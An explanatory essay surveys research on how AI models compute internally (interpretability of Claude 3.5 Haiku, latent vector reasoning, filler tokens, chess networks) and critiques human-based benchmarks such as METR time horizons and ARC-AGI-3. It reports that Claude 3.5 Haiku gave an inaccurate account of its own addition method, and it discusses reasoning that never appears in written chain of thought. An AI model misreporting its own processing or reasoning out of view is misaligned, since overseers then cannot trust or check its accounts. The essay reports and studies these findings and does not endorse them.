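Hollard and Delius could only infer from response times how their pigeons matched shapes. Researchers who study an AI model can read every number inside it while it runs, change some of them and see how the answer changes. This gives much more direct evidence of the model's methods, but a large model contains so many numbers that researchers can usually follow only a small part of what it does.

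### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, arrives at its answers. They worked with features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They mapped which features strengthen which others, then suppressed or swapped some of them to check the map.

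The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding roughly 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate what amounts to an entry in a memorised table, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two results give 95.

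This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 from the second path leaves only 95. People memorise the sums of single digits too, but in the school method they have to add the units and carry the 1 before they can finish the tens, whereas the model runs both paths at the same time.

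When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced this exchange too and found the same features as before, so the model had not used the method it described. Lindsey and colleagues think this happens because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process. A test that marked the working would give the model credit for a method it didn't use.

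The feature for adding 6 and 9 also turned up in texts without sums. One was a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959, so the model had to predict 1995 as the publication year. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the calculation and that the method is useful beyond arithmetic exercises.

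The same study found methods that look much more human. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. When writing a rhyming couplet, it often chose candidate rhyme words before starting the second line. The model did all this without a written chain of thought, so processing inside a forward pass can be sequential as well as parallel.

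Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published their successes. They also traced a simplified copy of the model that doesn't match the original exactly. Their work shows that unfamiliar methods exist in a model that people use every day, but not how common they are.

### Addition by rotation

Researchers had already found an even less familiar way of adding in a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 = 4 because the count restarts after 12. Their clock had 113 hours, and the network saw about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers during training. It first memorised these pairs and only much later learned to add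 the others.

The network turned numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 7 becomes 210. Together they make 480 degrees, which is a full circle plus 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. The network stored the sine and cosine of each angle and combined them with rules from trigonometry, such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

It then scored each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. In the 12-hour example, 4 would score 1 (cos 0°), 5 would score about 0.87 (cos 30°), and 10 would score −1 (cos 180°).

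On a clock with 113 hours, the numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to separate them reliably. The network therefore used five clocks at once, whose hands turn by different angles for each hour. A wrong answer may score almost as well as the right one on one clock, but it does badly on another, so the right answer has the highest total. The network failed when the researchers removed the five clocks from its calculations, but it did no worse when they removed everything else of this kind.

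Nobody had taught the network this method. Engineers know the trigonometry well, but nobody uses it to add small whole numbers. However, the network could only do modular addition, which people can do too. Like the example of 36 + 59, this shows that training can produce an effective and very unfamiliar method, but not that the method gives a system an ability people lack.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

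Some researchers want models to do longer reasoning without words too. A language model's last layer produces a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Normally the software uses this vector to pick a token, and only that token goes back in as input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the whole vector back in instead. The model can then take several steps before it writes a word. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

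A vector might hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a token commits the model to one. To test this, Hao and colleagues made a set of puzzles called ProsQA. In each puzzle, the model gets a list of statements about made-up categories, such as "every dax is a wug", and must work out which of two categories something belongs to. Many chains of statements lead to neither category, so it helps to consider several at once.

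They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They first trained it on solutions written out in words, then replaced the written steps with vectors, one step at a time. They also tried the same training schedule with no vectors, and with a fixed "pause" token in place of each vector. The table gives the accuracy of each version on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, and on ProsQA.

| Version of the model | GSM8K | ProsQA |
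|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Trained on answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training, pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's training, neither | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Coconut scored 19.5 percentage points higher than written steps on the puzzles and 8.8 points lower on the word problems. It used about 14 tokens and vectors per puzzle instead of 49, and about 8 per word problem instead of 25.

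In the last two rows, almost all of the gain on the puzzles remains without vectors, so it probably came from the training schedule. On the word problems, vectors raised accuracy from 21.6% to 34.1%, which suggests that they helped there.

Hao and colleagues also made the model switch back to words after one or two vectors, to see which step it would write next. In one puzzle, four categories could come first. After one vector, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to lempus. After two, it gave 0.87 to rorpus, which follows from a different first step, grimpus. A model that had already written "lempus" would have had to go back to reach rorpus. The researchers saw this as a form of breadth-first search, which extends every route by one step before it extends any route by two.

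### A small example of searching several routes at once

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains how a transformer could do this. Suppose a map has one-way roads from S to A and B, from A to C, from B to D, and from D to T. Another town, X, has a road to C but no road leading in. The question is whether a traveller starting at S can get to T or to X.

A model that writes its steps has to try either A or B first. If it tries A, it gets stuck at C and has to start again. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, each town has a vector at right angles to those of all the other towns. Each thought is the sum of the vectors for every town reachable so far, rescaled to length 1.

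| Step | Towns in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 1 |
| 1 | S, A, B | 0.58 |
| 2 | S, A, B, C, D | 0.45 |
| 3 | S, A, B, C, D, T | 0.41 |

The first of the transformer's two layers gathers the start and end of each road in one place. The second finds every road that starts at a town in the current vector and adds the town where that road ends. After three steps, T has a weight of 0.41 and X has 0, so the model answers T.

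The search follows routes in parallel but moves along each one a town at a time, since T can't enter the vector before D. Zhu and colleagues proved that the number of steps never has to exceed the greatest distance between two towns. The best method known for a transformer that writes out its steps and has a fixed number of layers needs a number of tokens that grows with the square of the number of towns. For 100 towns, the search needs fewer than 100 vectors, compared with something like 10,000 tokens for the written method. Zhu and colleagues left open whether a faster written method exists. Their own method needs longer vectors to represent more towns, so it takes fewer steps but requires a wider network.

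This fits the more general result in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, which recommends latent reasoning for problems that parallel methods solve efficiently and written reasoning for more complex ones.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA, and it solved nearly all the puzzles. With written steps, a model of the same size solved about 75% and a 12-layer model 83%, where guessing would give 50%. The vectors resembled the ones in the proof, except that they gave extra weight to the newest towns and to those on the correct route. The model kept track of other routes even though its training examples showed only correct ones. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains this mathematically for a simplified version of the model, in which training limits how strongly the model can favour a single route.

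### Whether trained models really search in parallel

More recent studies cast doubt on whether this happens in models first trained on ordinary text. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the vectors and measured how much accuracy fell. A two-layer model trained from scratch fell from 94.5% to 13.8%, so it relied on them. But GPT-2 and three newer models, all trained on ordinary text before their Coconut training, lost no more than one percentage point each.

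In GPT-2, the final answer was the most likely before the first vector and stayed so throughout. The model seems to have solved the puzzle in a single forward pass and then copied the answer from vector to vector. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think ordinary training discourages a model from holding several options at once, because it teaches the model to commit to one token in its last layers.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same search-like pattern in a model that couldn't have produced it by feeding vectors back. This model had gone through Coconut's training schedule with learned tokens that stayed the same for every puzzle. Removing the vectors from Coconut itself hardly changed accuracy on the puzzles, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 35.7% to 7.7%. Yet it was on the puzzles that the vectors had appeared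 to hold several routes, while on GSM8K they showed little sign of holding several intermediate results at once.

Even the drop on GSM8K depends on how the model was trained. A variant of Coconut trained on the stages in a less regular order scored 39.1% without its vectors, up from 30.8% with them. Different training methods might produce real parallel search, but there seems to be a trade-off. *MUX* (2026) cites research in which methods that discouraged shortcuts also made it harder for the vectors to hold several hypotheses, and proposes a training method meant to avoid this. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) examines the question in chess, and its subtitle favours "weights over the scratchpad", meaning what training has built into the network rather than the vectors it passes along.

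Parallel search in vectors is therefore possible in theory and happens in some small models trained for one kind of puzzle. The evidence that it happens in models with ordinary training is poor. But all these experiments used small models, so we can't infer much from them about what the largest models could learn to do.

Calling GPT-2's success without vectors a "shortcut" may also understate it. If its method works on puzzles unlike those it trained on, the model has learned to do in one forward pass what a person would do by following one statement after another.

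### Chess without search

Conventional chess programs search through possible moves and replies, comparing many thousands of resulting positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play without this search. They used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, and trained the transformer to predict these estimates. To play, the transformer scored every legal move in the current position, using one forward pass for each, and chose the one with the highest score.

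The chess model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is about grandmaster level there. This is strong evidence that a fixed amount of mostly parallel computation can match play that people associate with careful calculation.

The transformer's rating against other chess programs was much lower, at about 2300. It sometimes failed to make progress in positions it had practically won, so the researchers let Stockfish finish such games. It also learned from Stockfish, which does search, so much of the step-by-step work was done before the game began, and the transformer learned to approximate the results. Playing without search also doesn't rule out looking ahead, since the network's layers could work through a few moves in order.

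Grandmasters also see good moves at a glance, especially in fast games, after years of practice that included a lot of calculation. The transformer's method may be closer to this intuition than to anything non-human.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is a better place to look for unfamiliar ideas because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network with search. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in the network's activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from weaker ones. They kept only the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

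The researchers then worked with four leading grandmasters. Each first tried to solve puzzles chosen to illustrate these patterns, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last round than in the first. Some of AlphaZero's ideas went against usual chess principles, for example by giving up material for an advantage that appeared only much later.

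The study tested only four players, and they may have improved because seeing several surprising solutions led them to look for surprising moves in general. Still, they had studied chess all their lives, so any improvement after so little practice is notable. Much like Ayumu and the pigeons, they learned from examples, without having each idea explained in words.

The fact that people could learn these ideas both supports and weakens the argument about tests. It shows that a system can learn something useful that no human expert had thought to look for, so experts writing a test might leave it out. But an idea that a grandmaster can pick up from a few puzzles isn't beyond human thought, and people can write test questions for it once they know about it.

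The experiment doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers selected patterns that could be taught to another network, so they would have discarded any that couldn't. There may be many such unteachable patterns or almost none.

### What current models solve without written steps

If a forward pass does a lot of useful processing, models should be able to solve some fairly hard problems without a chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in December 2025 by making recent models answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition mathematics problems this way.

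He then put meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 upwards, between the question and the answer, and the score rose to 51%. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect.

Filler gives the network more places to do calculations side by side, in the same number of layers. Unlike a chain of thought, it contains no intermediate results for the model to read back, so it adds mostly parallel processing and very little sequential depth. This makes it useful for studying the two separately.

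In another post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt used questions that require recalling several facts in a row. Finding the capital of the state containing Dallas takes two steps, or hops, and finding the river that runs through that capital takes three. With 300 numbers as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions.

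Longer chains seem disproportionately hard. If Gemini 3 Pro had the same chance of success on every hop, 46% on two hops would imply about 68% per hop and 31% on three hops, well above the 18% it scored without filler. This gap is consistent with the model sometimes running out of layers, though the three-hop questions may also have used harder facts. Greenblatt also couldn't fully switch off Gemini's written reasoning. He counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but thinks there is a small chance the scores are still much too high.

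The ability to use filler seems new. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that an earlier experiment replaced the chain of thought in commercial models with rows of dots and found no benefit. In the paper's own tests, the benefit grew with the amount of filler, levelled off, and then shrank when the filler became very long.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic and multiplication with no written steps. Many improved with filler. The Claude Opus models and Gemini 3 Flash improved the most, and GLM-5 didn't improve measurably. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of the four-digit multiplications right without filler and all of them with it. The study doesn't present its results as a ranking because some companies don't let testers write the start of a model's answer, which makes it harder to suppress written reasoning.

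### How much written steps still add

These gains are much smaller than those from written steps. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score by 6 percentage points, while a chain of thought raised the mathematics scores of Kurtulush's models by 54 to 68 points. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differed. Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 was too weak to do well on GSM8K with any method, but it too did best with written steps.

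Models' reliance on written steps to solve hard problems is probably the best evidence against a strong reading of the argument about parallel thought. If single forward passes contained a powerful form of reasoning that tests overlooked, models should not need to write so much. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, the parallel computation within a forward pass is weak by itself.

The current gains from filler may underestimate what a forward pass could do, for two reasons. First, developers train models extensively to reason in writing but, as far as outsiders can tell, hardly at all to use filler. Second, mathematics problems suit step-by-step work, so they are a poor test of what parallel processing does best, such as taking in a whole picture or judging a chess position.

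The size of the parallel part isn't fixed either. Most people would need paper for four-digit multiplication, but GPT-5.5 can do it almost perfectly while writing only the answer. A tester who assumed that a model can do only what the steps it writes down account for would underestimate it.

### What a model can put into words

Claude's wrong account of its addition raises the question of how much of its own processing a model could describe. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this at Anthropic with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. They calculated how a slight change to activity in a given layer would affect the words a model writes, immediately or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. For any pattern of activity, the lens then lists the words the pattern tends to make more likely.

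The averaging picks out what the model is ready to mention in many contexts, whether or not it does in this one. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. In other tests, it showed that a model had detected a bug in some code or identified what a protein does from its raw sequence.

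The researchers call this small part of the model's activity the J-space. Most of the model's features lie outside it, but the model can use what is in it very flexibly. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active there, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and recall simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This fits the results on written steps. The model does much of its processing competently in a form it probably can't put into words, but difficult reasoning seems to rely on the small part it can put into words, even when it writes nothing down.

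Gurnee and colleagues intend the comparison with people. In global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel and outside awareness, and a few results at a time enter a shared workspace where other processes can use them. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache commented on the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and their questions led Gurnee and colleagues to revise parts of the study before it came out. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model works just like a brain. For example, activity in the brain's workspace goes back and forth between regions, while in a forward pass it only moves from earlier layers to later ones. They also take no position on whether the model has experiences.

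The experiment may make the boundary between what a model can and can't express look sharper than it is. The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, so it misses those that take several words, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Some concepts that appear inexpressible may therefore be ones the lens fails to detect. But even a perfect lens of this kind would only list words, and a model can use a method correctly while describing a different one, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with addition.

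## Tests that use human performance as the scale

Several well-known tests use people as the scale for a model's success. Some use the time people take on the same tasks, some use the number of moves people need, and others use a list of abilities from human psychology. Each comparison assumes something about people that may not hold for a machine.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the research non-profit METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which many forecasts of AI progress use. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

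The original test had 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, timed them, and averaged only the times of successful attempts. About half of the attempts at tasks longer than a minute failed.

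The formula for a model's chance of success on a task is

probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch index. If *h* is one hour and β is 1 (with natural logarithms), the model should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A METR methods note (2026) gives the task length for any success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

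In the Epoch index, a benchmark's difficulty depends on how well AI models do on it. METR's formula instead uses the time a task takes people as its difficulty, so it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines.

### Two tasks in the wrong order

Suppose the model with a one-hour horizon gets two tasks. The first is to read 480 one-page repair reports and list those that mention a cracked hinge. At a minute a page, this takes a person eight hours. The second is to work out which of five tangled cables in a photograph leads to the red plug. This takes a person ten seconds. The model judges 99.99% of the pages correctly but sees the cables so badly that it has to guess.

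| Task | Human time | Success predicted by the formula | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair reports | 8 hours | 11% | 95% |
| Tangled cables | 10 seconds | 99.7% | 20% |

The reports take a person 2,880 times as long, but the cables are harder for this model.

METR wouldn't count the reports as an eight-hour task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and explanations, requires each task to be a unit of work that doesn't split trivially into independent pieces. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It would likewise treat the earlier example of checking 1,000 unrelated documents as one task repeated 1,000 times, not as a chain of 1,000 dependent steps.

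But METR avoids the error by leaving out wide problems, meaning those that split easily into parts. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. The measure favours sequential work by design, so a model could become much better at taking in thousands of pages at once without its horizon rising. People also have to judge which tasks split easily, and they may be wrong about a task like following five cups through 1,024 swaps, which looks sequential but can be split.

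The cables would not appear in METR's test either, because it covers mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Similar problems occur in other fields. The January note reports that models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks, partly because the models saw poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as further examples, and concludes that the time humans take on tasks can't explain all improvements in AI.

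### How well human time predicts difficulty

Within software, the time humans take is a much better guide to how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for AI, largely from which models had solved it, and compared this with how long the task took humans. Tasks that took humans longer were generally harder for the models.

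The exception was tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, which were all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If human time captured everything that made these tasks hard, GPT-5 should have succeeded on each of them about half the time.

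Even so, measuring difficulty by human time doesn't seem to make METR rank models wrongly on these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's ability on their own difficulty scale, without converting the scores back into hours. After they stretched and shifted that scale to fit METR's horizons, the scores were almost identical to the horizons. Human time therefore mainly supplies the units, and the larger risk is that the test leaves out whole kinds of task.

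Units based on human time may not transfer well to other subjects. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success at understanding video, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of paid work.

### Long tasks and missing human times

Long tasks are the least likely to have measured human times. In the original test, Kwa and colleagues estimated the times for 21 of 169 tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the test in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged version use an expert's estimate because METR couldn't get valid human times. METR acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have no measured times.

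This is mostly because of the human hours required. The human attempts for the original paper took 2,529 hours in total. If four people each spent a working month, or 167 hours, on a single task, that would take 668 hours, about a quarter of that total. Some of the four might also fail, which would leave fewer usable times.

For the hardest tasks, then, the human scale is based largely on guesses about how long people would take. The January note argues that random errors in these guesses hardly matter, because task lengths vary by a factor of about 10,000. But if METR consistently guessed too high or too low for long tasks, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

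The result also depends on which people METR times. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A model that can do a contractor's five-hour job may be doing work that would take a maintainer between about 17 minutes and an hour.

The measure has also become less reliable as AI models have improved. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the 95% interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged test as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do almost all of it. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

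METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

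Here people judge the designs as well as set the time scale. Experts might reject a good idea because it is unfamiliar, much as grandmasters might have rejected some of AlphaZero's moves before studying them. But when experts find nothing useful in any of the designs, the more likely explanation is that the models are weak at this task.

### ARC-AGI and its human starting point

ARC-AGI tries to test learning rather than existing knowledge. The AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence in terms of how efficiently a system acquires new skills, published the first version in 2019. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) explains that ARC-AGI's puzzles require no language or specialist facts, only what researchers call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, basic topology (for example, whether a shape is closed) and simple whole-number arithmetic. Children typically acquire this knowledge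 before age four.

This makes the test fairer between people from different backgrounds, but not necessarily between people and machines. A system that doesn't see a patch of coloured squares as an object may fail before its ability to learn rules is tested. Puzzles that people find easy because of core knowledge also can't show what a system with different starting assumptions would learn quickly. The training puzzles partly address the first problem because they use all the core knowledge the test requires.

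ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. *Schema* (2026) describes them as visual games on a 64-by-64 grid, in which players must discover both the rules and the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for their own evaluations and 55 for a private competition.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores a player on how few actions it takes to complete each level, compared with people. The formula is

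level score = (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

Here *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more in the score for the whole game.

Counting actions is a sensible way to measure learning because it shows how much experience a player needed, but it assumes that experience is scarce, as it is for people. A learner like the pigeons, which needed many trials but ended up accurate, would score close to zero on a new game. Slow learning might not matter in a real setting where a machine can try things millions of times without risk.

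The maximum score of 115% hides differences between AIs that beat the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 9 and one that takes 5 both get the maximum. The games also include no problems that people can't solve. ARC-AGI-3 can therefore show that a system has caught up with people, but very little about how far ahead it is.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisers used two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also used OpenAI's features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The table gives some of the results by reasoning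 effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best results were 62.7% on the first harness and 99.9% on the second. The games and the model were the same, so the difference came from what Astra could remember between moves. Even with no reasoning effort, it did far better on the second harness than with maximum effort on the first.

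ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which it regards as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models from all companies under the same simple conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

People who play these games remember what they have seen without deciding what to write down. The Standard harness therefore tests note-taking as well as learning, and the 62.7% score seems to understate how well Astra can learn the games. This is unusually clear evidence that the conditions of a test can hide an ability. But it isn't evidence of wordless or parallel thought, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the second harness preserves, and that reasoning may be ordinary text.

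Comparisons between models still need the same harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%.

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. In a statement published by OpenAI, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure for longer.

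ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The measure also leaves out cost. Participants received about $13 per game attempted, while Astra's run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, an average of about $470 for each of the 55 games.

### Definitions of AGI from human psychology

Some researchers use theories of human intelligence to decide which abilities to test. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which builds on John Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities, and gives each of ten domains 10% of the total score.

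| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores for each ability are more useful than the total. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and reasoning, but both scored zero for storing new memories. Someone who saw only the total rise from 27% to 57% might expect steady progress towards 100% and miss this unchanged weakness.

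Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage gets 9 points for these two domains, as many as one with 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed. Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent, however fast it is. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the plain average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of 0 because it scores 0 on long-term memory storage. That seems too harsh, but it shows how much the total depends on the formula. The formula matters less for people, because hardly any healthy adult has excellent knowledge and no ability to form new memories.

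Psychologists derived the list of domains from differences between people, so it is likely to miss abilities that everyone shares equally or that nobody has. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory domains from an original list of 16, which includes smell, touch and bodily movement. The exclusion is reasonable for software without a body, but it makes the definition a poor guide to robots. Each domain can contribute at most 10% of the total score, so a system with vastly superhuman knowledge can't score higher on knowledge than a well-educated adult.

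Google DeepMind published a similar proposal in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that relates AI systems' capabilities to human cognitive abilities. An automated summary by Endigest lists ten of these abilities, including perception, attention, learning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and social cognition. According to the summary, testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of people, then see where each system falls in the human range.

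Unlike a single pass mark, a human range could show that a system is better than 80% of people at one thing but only 10% at another. But two systems that beat everyone would be tied, however different they were. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the tests, so the framework was at first only a plan for measurement.

### One attempt or many

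Human exams normally give each candidate one attempt and no help. Testers have to decide whether to apply the same limits to a machine that can make many attempts at once or divide the work between copies of itself.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is an Epoch AI benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had settled by August 2026. An AI must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models, and GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, a score of 3%.

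Without these limits, the total is much higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also lists solutions that Epoch AI found with larger budgets or different set-ups, and solutions from anyone else, with or without AI. By 29 October, the list included solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%. Many of these came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month.

The comparison shows that 3% is one model's result under one set of conditions and a poor estimate of what AI in general could solve that autumn. The rise from 2 to 17 doesn't measure what extra attempts add, because the outside solvers had more time and no fixed budget, and may have used other models or human help.

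How much repeated attempts help depends on why a model fails. If it has a 3% chance of solving each conjecture on every attempt, it would solve about 62% of them in 32 attempts at each. If it always solves the same two conjectures, or 3% of the set, and never any others, it would still solve only those two after 32 attempts.

The evidence suggests that models often fail repeatedly on the same problems. In METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while a statistical model that treated the runs as independent predicted about 60%. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on an earlier set of mathematics problems and concluded that another 100 attempts would not reveal many new solutions. Extra attempts help, but usually less than they would if attempts were independent.

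Whether repeated attempts should count as part of a model's ability depends on whether the wrong answers can be filtered out automatically. In Lean, a program can find the one correct proof among 32 attempts, so a success rate of one in 32 is enough to produce a finished result. But if a model gives 32 different diagnoses of a patient, someone still has to work out which is right. METR runs each task six times and averages the results, so a model that succeeds once gets about 17% for that task, though it would get full marks on a test that counted any success.

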